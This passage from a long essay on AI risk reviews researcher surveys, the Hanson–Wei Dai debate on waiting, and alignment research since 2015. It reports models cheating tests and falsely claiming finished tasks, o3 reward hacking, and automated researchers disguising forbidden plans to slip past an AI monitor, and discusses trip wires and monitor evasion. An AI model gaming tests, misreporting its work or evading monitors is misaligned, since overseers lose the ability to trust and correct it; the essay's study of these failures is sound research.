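Most of the researchers agreed that Russell's argument pointed to a real problem. Only 11% said it did not, another 19% said the problem was not important, and the other 70% called it at least moderately important. If the same people answered both questions, at least 33% of them thought the problem was at least moderately important but less valuable to work on than other problems. These people would count as supporters of Hawking if asked only about the problem's importance, but as critics if asked only about the value of working on it now.

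The survey had no question about respondents' reasons. Someone in that 33% may have thought the danger too distant, seen no way to make progress yet, or found other problems more useful. Someone could also answer "less valuable" and still want a few people to begin. Hawking wanted the field to change its goal, but he did not ask every researcher to drop other problems for this one.

Support was much higher on a second question in the same survey, which asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research compared with the present. Of the respondents, 48% wanted more and 12% wanted less. The survey defined safety research broadly. The examples printed in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) include research on long-term existential risks, making algorithms easier to interpret, formal verification, and policies to spread the benefits of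 AI. Dennis, who preferred verification to worrying about Hawking's scenario, could therefore have supported more safety research without changing her mind.

Survey respondents also assessed the step in Hawking's argument from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion. The argument they were given was that AI would do nearly all research, creating a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The median respondent gave it about even odds of being broadly correct. But the median estimate was only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people within two years of outperforming them at every task, and a 50% chance within thirty years. Researchers who expect the slower course have less reason to try to solve every problem in advance.

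AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 738 people replied in 2022 (a 17% response rate) and 2,778 in 2023 (15%). The 2022 survey drew its participants from the same two conferences as before, and the 2023 survey added three more conferences and a journal.

### Who chose to answer

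In 2023, 70% of the researchers who answered the survey wanted more priority for safety research, but the response rate was 15%. If everyone who did not reply disagreed, the true share would be about 11%, and if they all agreed it would be about 96%. Neither extreme is plausible, but applying the 70% figure to everyone invited requires some evidence that the people who replied resemble the rest.

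Grace and colleagues offered $50 for taking part, described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and compared samples of respondents and non-respondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average. So the survey is least informative about senior researchers and those in companies, who have the most influence over the field. Among respondents, seniority made little difference to forecasts of very bad outcomes. Only 10% said they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample.

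*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of the audience at a Harvard event, taken before the event began. Attendees answered a question from the 2023 survey, with small changes, about the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among AI researchers in 2023. Two years of progress in AI and the changes to the question may account for part of the difference, but the attendees had also chosen to go to a talk on extinction, so they were not a random sample.

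AI researchers are not a random sample of informed people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what the field can achieve. This optimism could lead them to expect powerful AI too soon, but also to worry too little about its effects.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed AI experts to find out why some put the chance of catastrophe near zero and others near certainty. He found that many were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that those who knew least about these ideas were also the least concerned. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) summarises the two camps he found as those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

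Field's result might mean that the arguments persuade people who study them, and that polls of all AI researchers therefore understate how convincing they are. It might equally mean that worried people read about safety and unworried people do not. A single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Field also asked when people should build artificial general intelligence. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the answers: never, eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. These answers do not show when respondents think research on controlling it should start, since someone who wants to build it soon may also want the safety work finished first.

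### How wording moves the answers

In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers how many years would pass before machines had a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. Their combined answer was 17 years. Others estimated the probability of this happening by fixed dates, and their answers implied 34 years. Averaging the two results gives 2047. For the automation of every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same event, the date was 2116.

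Answers about extinction also depended on how the question was worded, so a single median is not a reliable estimate of how dangerous the field thinks AI is. Grace and colleagues asked one group how likely future AI advances were to cause extinction or a similar disaster, and the median answer was 5%. They asked another group how likely human inability to control advanced AI was to cause the same outcome, and the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so the second probability should not be higher than the first.

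This is less of a problem for comparisons between years, because AI Impacts kept the wording of most questions the same.

### How far opinion moved

| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is more than moderately important | 39% | a majority | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | a majority | 57% |
| It is more valuable to work on today than other problems | 8% | not the general view | not the general view |
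| Society should give safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |
| Year with a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |

The 2016 figure for priority is 49% here because the later paper's figure differs by a point from the original report's. By 2023 a majority thought Russell's problem was very important or among the most important in the field, but respondents still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. Grace and colleagues say respondents rated it as more urgent than in 2016, so opinion also moved towards starting work sooner.

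Support for safety research in the broad sense rose by 21 percentage points, from about half of respondents to more than two-thirds. The samples for this question were small in 2016 (167 people) and 2022 (263), but chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than ten points between samples of that size. Respondents also judged priority relative to the time of their survey, so if the amount of safety research grew between surveys, someone who answered "more" in 2023 wanted a higher level than someone who answered "more" in 2016.

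Support for safety research rose by 19 of the 21 points between 2016 and the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The expected date of machines that outperform people at every task moved by only one year in that period. Between 2022 and 2023 it moved 13 years closer, but support rose by only two points. Researchers therefore do not seem to have changed their minds mainly because they thought the danger was nearer, although one would expect that if their chief objection had been that it was far off.

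In 2023, 55% of the AI researchers surveyed said that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due almost entirely or to a large extent to misunderstandings of AI research. The survey also asked how much concern eleven possible developments deserved over the next thirty years, and 86% said the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share who chose extreme concern, just behind AI that makes discrimination worse. Since 70% wanted more safety research, many respondents must have supported that research while also thinking that the public's concerns came largely from misunderstandings, much as Shanahan did in 2014.

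## Is it better to wait until the systems exist?

Like many researchers in the 2016 survey, the economist Robin Hanson thinks that controlling advanced AI matters but would not give it priority today. In a September 2019 interview, published as AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that AI will be a big part of the world when it arrives and at some point will deserve a fair amount of effort. He objects to making that effort long before anyone knows what the systems will look like.

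### Hanson's case

Hanson presumes that money for research on any distant problem is better invested now and spent later, because people will know more about the problem by then and the money will pay for more research. He thinks spending it now requires a special reason, such as a choice that people can influence only early on. Ord's point about nearsightedness is similar, but Hanson goes further, because he thinks it is also too soon to train people or build up a research field.

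Hanson asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. They could have done almost nothing useful, and founding a field to study these problems would have been absurd. The example is persuasive only if AI is similarly remote. Hanson thought in 2019 that human-level AI was at least a century away, and he accepted that people should start building a field when the time left is about as long as the field would take to build. Researchers in 2019 also had learning systems that might resemble later ones, whereas medieval scholars had no primitive nuclear weapon to examine. Hanson said he had no objection to safety research on current techniques if they were likely to produce human-level AI within twenty years, but he thought they were not.

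Hanson pointed out that when engineers anticipate accidents that have never happened, they work from a particular design. The designers of a nuclear power plant can ask what would happen if one pipe burst while another part broke, and then change the plan. He doubted that anyone could do this with an abstract description of a machine.

Hanson did not want everyone to ignore the subject, since somebody has to notice when it is time to start. He said that 100 people would probably be enough to think generally about what might go wrong, and that even 10 might do. The $1.75 million that AI Impacts counted in 2014 would have paid for about 17 people at a hypothetical $100,000 each, so Hanson's upper figure would have allowed the field that Hawking thought too small to grow almost sixfold. Hanson was more worried about the much larger number of people who, in his view, talk about little except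 AI risk when they discuss the future.

The rest of Hanson's case concerns who suffers when someone loses control of an AI. In 2017 he compared AI systems to firms, armies and governments, which are already more powerful than individuals and, he thinks, smarter. These organizations mostly stay under control because their owners have good reason to manage them well, and because the law, competitors, voters and social norms punish those that harm others. *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a taxi firm that uses an AI to schedule its cars. If the AI stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI that managed the whole firm might ignore the investors and do real damage before it ran out of money. But human managers sometimes seize control of firms too, and this rarely threatens anyone else. Where bystanders might get hurt, as with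 cars and planes, Hanson would rely on liability insurance.

Insurance works for accidents of ordinary size, but a company cannot pay for more damage than its assets and insurance cover. If a developer with $100 billion in assets and insurance causes $1 trillion of damage, others bear at least nine-tenths of the loss, so the developer has too little reason to prevent it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to make a claim. Losing control of an AI can also hurt outsiders before the AI is close to human-level, as happened in the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026.

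### The local intelligence explosion

Hanson allows one main exception to his advice to wait. Society should prepare early if a local intelligence explosion, or "foom", is likely to happen soon. In his description, this requires all of the following:

1. An AI and the small team behind it begin with resources that are tiny compared with the world's.
2. The team finds a big innovation in the system's design, or the system passes a threshold beyond which size brings unusual advantages, and the improved system helps the team find more innovations quickly.
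3. Other teams improve much less during this period.
4. The system becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as stealing resources or improving itself.
5. All this takes between a few hours and a few months.

Someone can expect machines to become far smarter than people soon without expecting foom, in which a single system rapidly becomes powerful enough to overwhelm all others. If foom did happen, courts and competitors would have neither the time nor the power to stop the system, and safety would depend on the design the team started with. People would have to prepare in advance because nobody could predict when or where it would happen. Hanson argues that courts and competition would still restrain AIs in a world where many of them compete, so anyone who thinks foom improbable should value early work by society at large much less. The firms that build AI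 should look after their own systems in either case.

The probability of foom depends on what Hanson calls lumpiness, the extent to which progress comes in a few large jumps instead of many small steps. Suppose people expect human-level AI in 200 years on average. If it depends on one discovery that is equally likely in any year, the chance of it arriving is 0.5% a year, or about 14% over the next thirty years. If it depends on thousands of small improvements, it will arrive within perhaps twenty years of the expected date, so the chance over the next thirty years is close to zero. Two people can therefore agree on the average date but disagree about whether to prepare now.

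Hanson thinks AI, like other fields, advances mostly through many small improvements rather than a few large ones. He noted that the most cited papers in any academic field receive a fairly small share of its citations, and that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary innovation, but citations measure how much attention researchers pay to a paper, not how much its idea improves a machine. A short list of technologies can also leave out exceptions such as fission, which made Szilard's chain reaction practical.

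Smooth progress can also have abrupt results. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2023, compares the present to a pile of uranium that is close to sustaining a chain reaction. After 1,000 rounds, 1,000 neutrons will dwindle to fewer than one if each leads on average to 0.99 others, but will grow to about 21 million if each leads to 1.01. A tiny improvement in the pile makes this difference, so a record of small improvements does not rule out an explosion. The comparison does not show that AI has such a threshold, though, or that only one team would cross it. If several laboratories improve at a similar pace, they might all cross it within months of each other, and the explosion would not be local in Hanson's sense.

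Hanson allows a second motive for early work, the wish to let the present generation control all future ones. He points out that people have never managed this with their descendants, whose values have changed enormously. He considers the problem very hard and perhaps not worth solving. But people can want to stop machines from killing or robbing them in their own lifetimes without wanting to dictate values to their distant descendants. If AI could do that kind of harm without foom, Hanson's two motives leave out an important reason to prepare.

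### Reasons that need no sudden jump

In 2017, the computer engineer Wei Dai drafted *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk* in reply to Hanson, listing four reasons. Wei Dai doubted that property rights would protect people from AIs far more capable than they are, even if there were thousands of different AIs. Hanson's restraints work between parties that need or can hurt each other, and a superintelligence might have less to fear from humans than a firm has from its customers. Competition among AIs could protect people only if some of the AIs sided with them.

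Wei Dai also argued that making an AI share human values would take extra resources, both to design it and to run it. If developers first deploy AIs that lack those values, safer ones may never catch up, so a solution would have to be ready before then. One reader objected that developers will work on control anyway, because an AI nobody can control is of no use to its owner. The same reader distinguished basic control from full agreement with human values, which is probably much harder. An AI could obey its owner well enough to sell and still not share human values.

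His other two reasons concern speed. AIs might take over the economy gradually by their own standards but quickly by human ones. By the time human-level AI makes the difficulty of alignment obvious, superintelligence may also be close, perhaps with the ability to change people's beliefs through propaganda. Both reasons assume that AI will change faster than people can respond, though neither requires a single system to overtake the rest of the world.

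Hanson answered that the speed of change matters less than whether people get enough warning and can move enough resources to the problem. He thought solving problems depended mostly on total resources, not time. Several readers disagreed. One guessed that a software project's output grows with the time spent multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. By that formula, a project that takes 10 people twenty years would need 10 billion people to finish in two, more than the world's population. Another replied that if the solution is a single insight that any small team might have, the chance of finding it rises roughly in line with the number of teams. Nobody knew which description fits alignment. An early start matters more if the research has many steps that must be done in order, since a search for one insight could wait.

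Wei Dai added that saving money does not increase the number of researchers available later. A funder who waits has more to spend, but if qualified people are scarce, funders will be competing to hire the same few. Keeping a researcher out of the field now does not produce more researchers in ten years. This is a good answer to the claim that resources grow when saved, though it supports training researchers more strongly than it supports research on particular designs.

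He conceded that he knew of no really good argument that human-level AI would come within a few decades. His case did not depend on one, because he thought the safest methods might require solving philosophical problems that could take a century. Hanson doubted that solving such problems would help much. He said people could do plenty of useful work on actual examples once they could see the form of the relevant systems.

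*Contra Hanson on AI Risk* also rejects the comparison with organisations, arguing that keeping a group of humans in line reveals very little about controlling a machine much smarter than the smartest human or organisation. This weakens Hanson's evidence, but a lack of good precedents is not evidence that control will fail. Much of the disagreement is about which side has to prove its case. Hanson complained in the discussion that his critic appealed only to uncertainty and offered no other basis for estimating how fast AI would improve. A reader of the 2022 essay complained in *Linkpost* that Hanson argues for safety instead of engaging with the arguments for risk.

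### Would a warning come in time?

Waiting is safe only if the warning comes early enough. Let w be the number of years between the first clear sign of danger and the danger itself, d the number of years people take to agree on what the sign means and to act, and y the lead time. Then waiting works if

w − d ≥ y

In a later post, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson predicted that the shift to an economy dominated by AI would take roughly a decade. He thought this was plenty of time to find alignment problems through ordinary software testing. But people must also solve the problems they find. If w is ten years and d is two, eight years remain, which is about as long as cryptographers spent on the post-quantum standards alone.

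People might also miss the sign. When Hanson asked why an AI's owners would fail to notice its early growth, a reader replied that developers had no good measure of the qualities that make a model dangerous, and no automatic way to stop training if a model showed them. Even with a working automatic stop, managers might decide to continue, because if they paused to work on safety, a competitor might catch up or impatient employees might take their knowledge elsewhere. The reader was describing practice in early 2023, but better measurements would solve only part of the problem, because somebody would still have to act on them.

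Hanson replied that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers began to leave. This is true of the taxi firm, whose passengers complain when no car comes. But tracking revenue cannot detect an AI that serves customers well only because it is not yet strong enough to do anything else. Such an AI would have to plan ahead and hide its aims, which is a lot to assume.

Faults do appear in less capable systems. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute report in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that when Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 faced impossible coding tasks, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks in 29% of samples. These findings support Hanson's expectation that problems will appear early and on a small scale. But by his own rule of dealing with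 problems when they appear, research on dishonest models is no longer premature. Wei Dai had suggested to Hanson that people might call for urgent work because they thought the important warning signs had already passed. Still, cheating on coding tests is not enough to tell how many years remain before a model could do serious harm.

Hanson also worried that early alarms would make people ignore later ones. He said enthusiasts have announced for fifty years that the time has come to colonise space, so the public may not believe them when it does. He suggested setting up a system to track progress and tell people when to begin. This would require few resources, but it depends on others believing the people who run it. It also needs a sign to appear in time, experts to agree about it and developers to act. If each step has an 80% chance of happening once the previous one has succeeded, the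 plan works only about half the time.

### Leaving the research to AI

AI now provides another reason to wait, because future systems may be able to do safety research faster and more cheaply than people. Work that takes a person a year today might then take a machine a few days. In April 2026, Anthropic asked in *Automated Alignment Researchers* whether language models could help to align themselves. Four months later, a study carried out with the company tested this on problems researchers already knew how to measure.

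In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) studied ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models. For each kind, other AI agents first surveyed the published research. Five automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote a short paper explaining it and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could see each other's results and build on them, but could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions.

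The score is the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the new method closes:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap. Each problem had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean to favour methods that improve on every test. With two tests, closing 90% of one gap and 10% of the other gives 30%, whereas an ordinary average would give 50%. The table gives the best result for each problem in their main runs.

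| Problem | What the model does wrong | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a substitute for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | States what it privately knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised | 67% |
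| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or acts on personal information where it should not | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

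For all ten problems, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. Selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and nearly always reduced the bad behaviour in simulated conversations designed to provoke it. But the models lost some general ability. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged it, but their check could miss a fall of up to about 11 to 13 points. The share of prompts on which a model followed every instruction fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them.

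Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas, covering seven of the ten problems, from 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research. Each person had up to eight hours. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, the model fees came to around $130, less than the $150 a person received for one hour. This excludes the cost of the processors.

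Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The humans submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents learned from repeated attempts. The automated score is also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so luck inflates it. The size of the agents' lead also depends on which humans they are compared with. On deception, Anthropic reports that automated methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, against 20% for the average human proposal. But it reports that Claude's best method was only 20% ahead of the best human one. Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose or build the tests, let AI search for promising methods and then refine what it finds.

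In another 30 runs, starting the agents from a human idea made no clear difference. But all the agents had already read the human literature, so this doesn't show that people can leave the research to AI. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods followed one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature survey from a sycophancy run, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they tried this only once. The agents also relied on tests that people had written, and would have had no score to improve without them. If everyone had waited for automated researchers, those systems would have had much less to work with.

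An early experiment came closer to what a developer would eventually need, a weaker model that can align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an unfinished version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Training on that data closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet was optimizing the same score that Chen and colleagues used for this comparison, and they did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training.

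### Who checks the automated researchers?

Chen and colleagues chose problems for which a test, rather than a person's opinion, decides whether a method works. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of alignment research can't be tested this way. Nobody can safely find out whether a very powerful AI is dangerous by releasing it and watching, so researchers have to study weaker models and artificial situations, then judge what the results imply. Experts can disagree about these judgements, and sometimes they all make the same mistake. An AI trained to win their approval may learn to make the mistakes they overlook. People could then release a dangerous system because the evidence for its safety looked convincing, even if no AI had tried to deceive them.

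They also worry about how people combine the evidence. Suppose ten AI-written papers each conclude that a new system is not secretly working against its users, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if all ten rest on the same assumption, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10%. Copies of one AI are likely to share assumptions because they share their training, and they can produce papers faster than people can read them.

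Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that human research has the same weaknesses, and their claim that AI will make them worse is mostly a prediction. The August study gives limited evidence on each side. Its monitors found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and none of those 39 produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported. Most of the cheating was resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a better score by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The agents often revealed their cheating in their written reasoning, but Anthropic warns that future models might not.

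Bowkis and colleagues see two main ways to make automated research trustworthy: train AI on tasks that people can check and hope that its good judgement carries over to tasks they can't, or break a hard question into parts that people can judge. Neither method yet works reliably for the hardest questions. People who want to delegate alignment to AI need to solve this problem before they rely on its answers, because an untrustworthy AI's assurance that its research is sound would be worth little. This work will also take time. Chen and colleagues expect automated alignment research to advance more slowly than capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get, so the period in which AI is good enough to help but not yet dangerous could be short.

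## What came of the research begun after 2014?

In 2015 Andrew Ng said he did not know how to work productively on preventing dangerous AI. Other people tried, and there is now a decade of results by which to judge whether anyone could. Three questions about each line of work matter more than how many papers it produced, because a field can publish a great deal without making any machine safer. The questions are whether the work reached systems that people use, whether somebody would have done it anyway, and whether it did harm.

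### The letter and the grants

In early January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, one of the four non-profits that Hawking and his co-authors had named, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI, and an open letter followed. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from the Cambridge centre that Hawking advised, lists him and Murray Shanahan among the first signatories. These included more than 70 AI scientists and safety researchers. More than 11,000 people eventually signed the letter.

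The Future of Life Institute's 2015 letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, recommends research on making increasingly capable AI do what people want, and claims that "there are concrete research directions that can be pursued today". It mentions pitfalls but not extinction. Yann LeCun and Oren Etzioni signed it too, although both disputed the danger. The signatures therefore show wide support for some research on the subject, but not that the signatories shared Hawking's fears.

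The letter came with a list of possible projects, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out in full. Its short-term half includes unemployment, privacy, autonomous weapons and the legal liability of driverless cars, so it covers much of what critics of long-term research wanted people to study. Its technical part has four headings:

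- Verification asks whether engineers built a system that meets its formal requirements.
- Validity asks whether those requirements were the right ones.
- Security concerns deliberate manipulation by outsiders.
- Control concerns whether people can still correct a system once it is running.

The long-term half uses the same headings to discuss machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. It suggests studying how a machine could learn human values by watching people, and how to design one that does not resist being switched off.

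Russell and colleagues argued that the chance of building such machines did not have to be high to justify a modest investment in research, just as a small risk of fire justifies home insurance. The comparison is sound about the size of the risk. However, an insurer has to pay if the house burns down, whereas research may produce nothing useful when people need it, which was Ng's concern.

Stop Killer Robots reports that Elon Musk announced a donation of $10 million on 15 January. By July the Future of Life Institute had chosen 37 teams from nearly 300 applicants and planned to give them about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. Part of the money came from Open Philanthropy, an American funder. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the final sum as $6.5 million, or about $2.2 million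 a year over three years, which is more than the $1.75 million that the two main organisations spent in 2014. The average project received about $59,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) describes as less than the expected cost of one graduate student. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, announced that AI Impacts had received $49,310 for a year's work.

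A year and a half after the projects began, Open Philanthropy reviewed them. The Future of Life Institute had counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended, but these figures measure activity more than results. The reviewers thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow, and nine others were promising and unlikely to have happened without the programme. Eight grants went to people or groups in the effective altruism community who would probably have done similar work anyway. The reviewers had also become more worried that researchers were calling work they already planned to do "safety research".

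The review is not independent. It reports the opinions of Daniel Dewey, who had co-written the list of priorities and helped to run the grant programme before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff read the text before publication. Despite these ties, he judged that only about a third of the 37 projects both looked promising and either owed their existence to the programme or were especially likely to help the field grow. He said he had little confidence in his judgements because he had not examined the projects in depth.

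### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Critics such as Jean-Gabriel Ganascia had complained that warnings about AI rested on no data. In June 2016, six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which listed five problems that people could study with existing machines. The problems concerned accidents, meaning harmful behaviour that a system's designers did not intend. The researchers thought that talk of superintelligence had led to imprecise speculation, and that people could discuss accidents productively without such extreme scenarios. They illustrated the problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

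| Problem | How the robot could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because this lets it clean faster |
| Reward hacking | It switches off its own vision so that it sees no mess |
| Scalable oversight | Nobody has time to check every item, so it throws away a lost phone along with the sweet wrappers |
| Safe exploration | While trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop into an electrical socket |
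| Distributional shift | It learned to clean offices, and its methods are dangerous in a factory |

Amodei and colleagues' discussion of side effects shows what researchers could achieve without building anything. A designer might deduct points whenever a robot changes its surroundings, but the robot would then have a reason to stop people from changing them. The designer could instead compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing. That fails when the robot is carrying a heavy box, because suddenly doing nothing means dropping it. The group found such flaws in several of their own proposals and suggested simple experiments, such as a simulated room full of vases that the robot has to learn to avoid without instructions.

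*Concrete Problems* acknowledged a large earlier literature on safe exploration and distributional shift. Russell's textbook had already described a vacuum cleaner that, when told to clean up as much dirt as possible, keeps dumping out the dirt it has collected and cleaning it up again. The paper's main contribution was to collect these problems, explain what they had in common and present them as ordinary machine-learning research.

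Of the problems on the list, later events most clearly confirmed reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Amodei and colleagues gave the example of a designer who notices that a robot cleans better when it uses more bleach, and so rewards it for using bleach. The robot may then pour bleach down the drain. They expected such behaviour to become more common as systems and their surroundings grew more complex.

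In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, found reward hacking in the best models of the time. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. The program found the correct answer, which the scoring software had already worked out, and returned it. An early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of attempts on one large set of tasks, but in every attempt at one task from another set. METR suggests that the model cheated more on the second set because it could see exactly how the scoring worked.

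When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for that fast program followed the user's intention, the model answered no every time. The cleaning robot, by contrast, has no information about what its owner wants. In another test, telling the model not to cheat made almost no difference. It still cheated in 14 of 20 attempts when the instructions presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, although METR thought the model could probably detect that the situation was artificial.

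Models seem to cheat partly because of how developers train them. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning, in which a program tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The rewards came largely from mathematics and coding problems that a computer can mark. Across eight tests, reinforcement learning raised the rate of cheating by 32% to 170%. In one test, a model had to summarise several articles, one of which was an empty file, and it cheated if it invented a summary instead of reporting the problem. Every model they tested exploited loopholes in most of the eight tests.

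Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues designed these settings to give models a chance to cheat, so the rates do not show how often models cheat in ordinary use. The trend is also not uniformly upward, since *EvilGenie* (2025) reports that reward hacking fell over time among Anthropic's reasoning models. However, all three commercial coding agents it tested did it at least sometimes. In *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), Gui found that nearly every model tried to find the answer instead of working it out, on tasks chosen to be hard enough to provoke this.

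Researchers in 2016 described a fault that appeared in much more capable systems nine years later, although they did not know those systems would be language models. They had less success with remedies. One suggestion was a "trip wire", a deliberate weakness that a well-behaved system would leave alone and that alerts people if the system exploits it. But they warned that a sufficiently capable system might recognise the trap. METR similarly worries that a model punished whenever a monitor catches it cheating may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. It suggests repairing the faulty scoring instead of punishing the cheating.

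Developers would have encountered reward hacking even if nobody had written about it in 2016, because programs that fake their results annoy customers. The early work may have helped developers recognise the problem sooner, but the high rates of reward hacking in 2025 suggest that recognising it was not enough to prevent it.

### Learning what people prefer

Designers who cannot write down everything they want might let a machine learn it from people's judgements. In their discussion of scalable oversight, Amodei and colleagues proposed training a second program to predict the reward from a few examples, then using its predictions when no person is available to judge. They suggested Atari video games as a test.

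Paul Christiano, who had signed the 2015 letter as a graduate student and was one of the six authors, carried out such a test within a year. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used a loop with four steps:

1. The learning program, or agent, tries things in a game or simulation.
2. A person watches pairs of clips, each lasting a second or two, and says which is closer to the desired behaviour.
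3. A second program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the clips people prefer.
4. The agent learns by reinforcement to do whatever the reward model scores highly, and produces new clips for people to compare.

The reward model turns scores into predictions about people's choices. If R(A) and R(B) are its total scores for two clips, then

probability that a person prefers A = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

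If R(A) is 2 and R(B) is 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that the person prefers A. If the person chooses B, training lowers R(A) and raises R(B), so the model makes a smaller error next time. The person only has to say which of two clips is better, without stating a rule or giving a mark out of ten.

A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips without anyone writing a formula for one. It learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. People made about 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game. The agents played some games well and others poorly, with human feedback on less than 1% of what they did.

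The experiments also uncovered failures. When the researchers trained the reward model once and then stopped updating it, an agent playing the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. In another case, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object moved between the object and the camera instead, and the person judging the clips approved because the hand appeared to be holding it. These failures provided data, which Ganascia had asked for, on how a method of control goes wrong.

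OpenAI then applied the method to language. GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, had learned to continue text, so it might answer a question by producing more questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the solution, InstructGPT, in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked four to nine answers to each of many thousands of prompts. Ranking nine answers yields 36 comparisons and is much faster than judging each pair separately. Finally, OpenAI trained the model by reinforcement learning against a reward model, as in 2017.

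People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, trained in much the same way, and other companies adopted the method for their assistants. Some later versions of the method let an AI make the comparisons or do without a separate reward model, but they still train the assistant on judgements about which answer is better.

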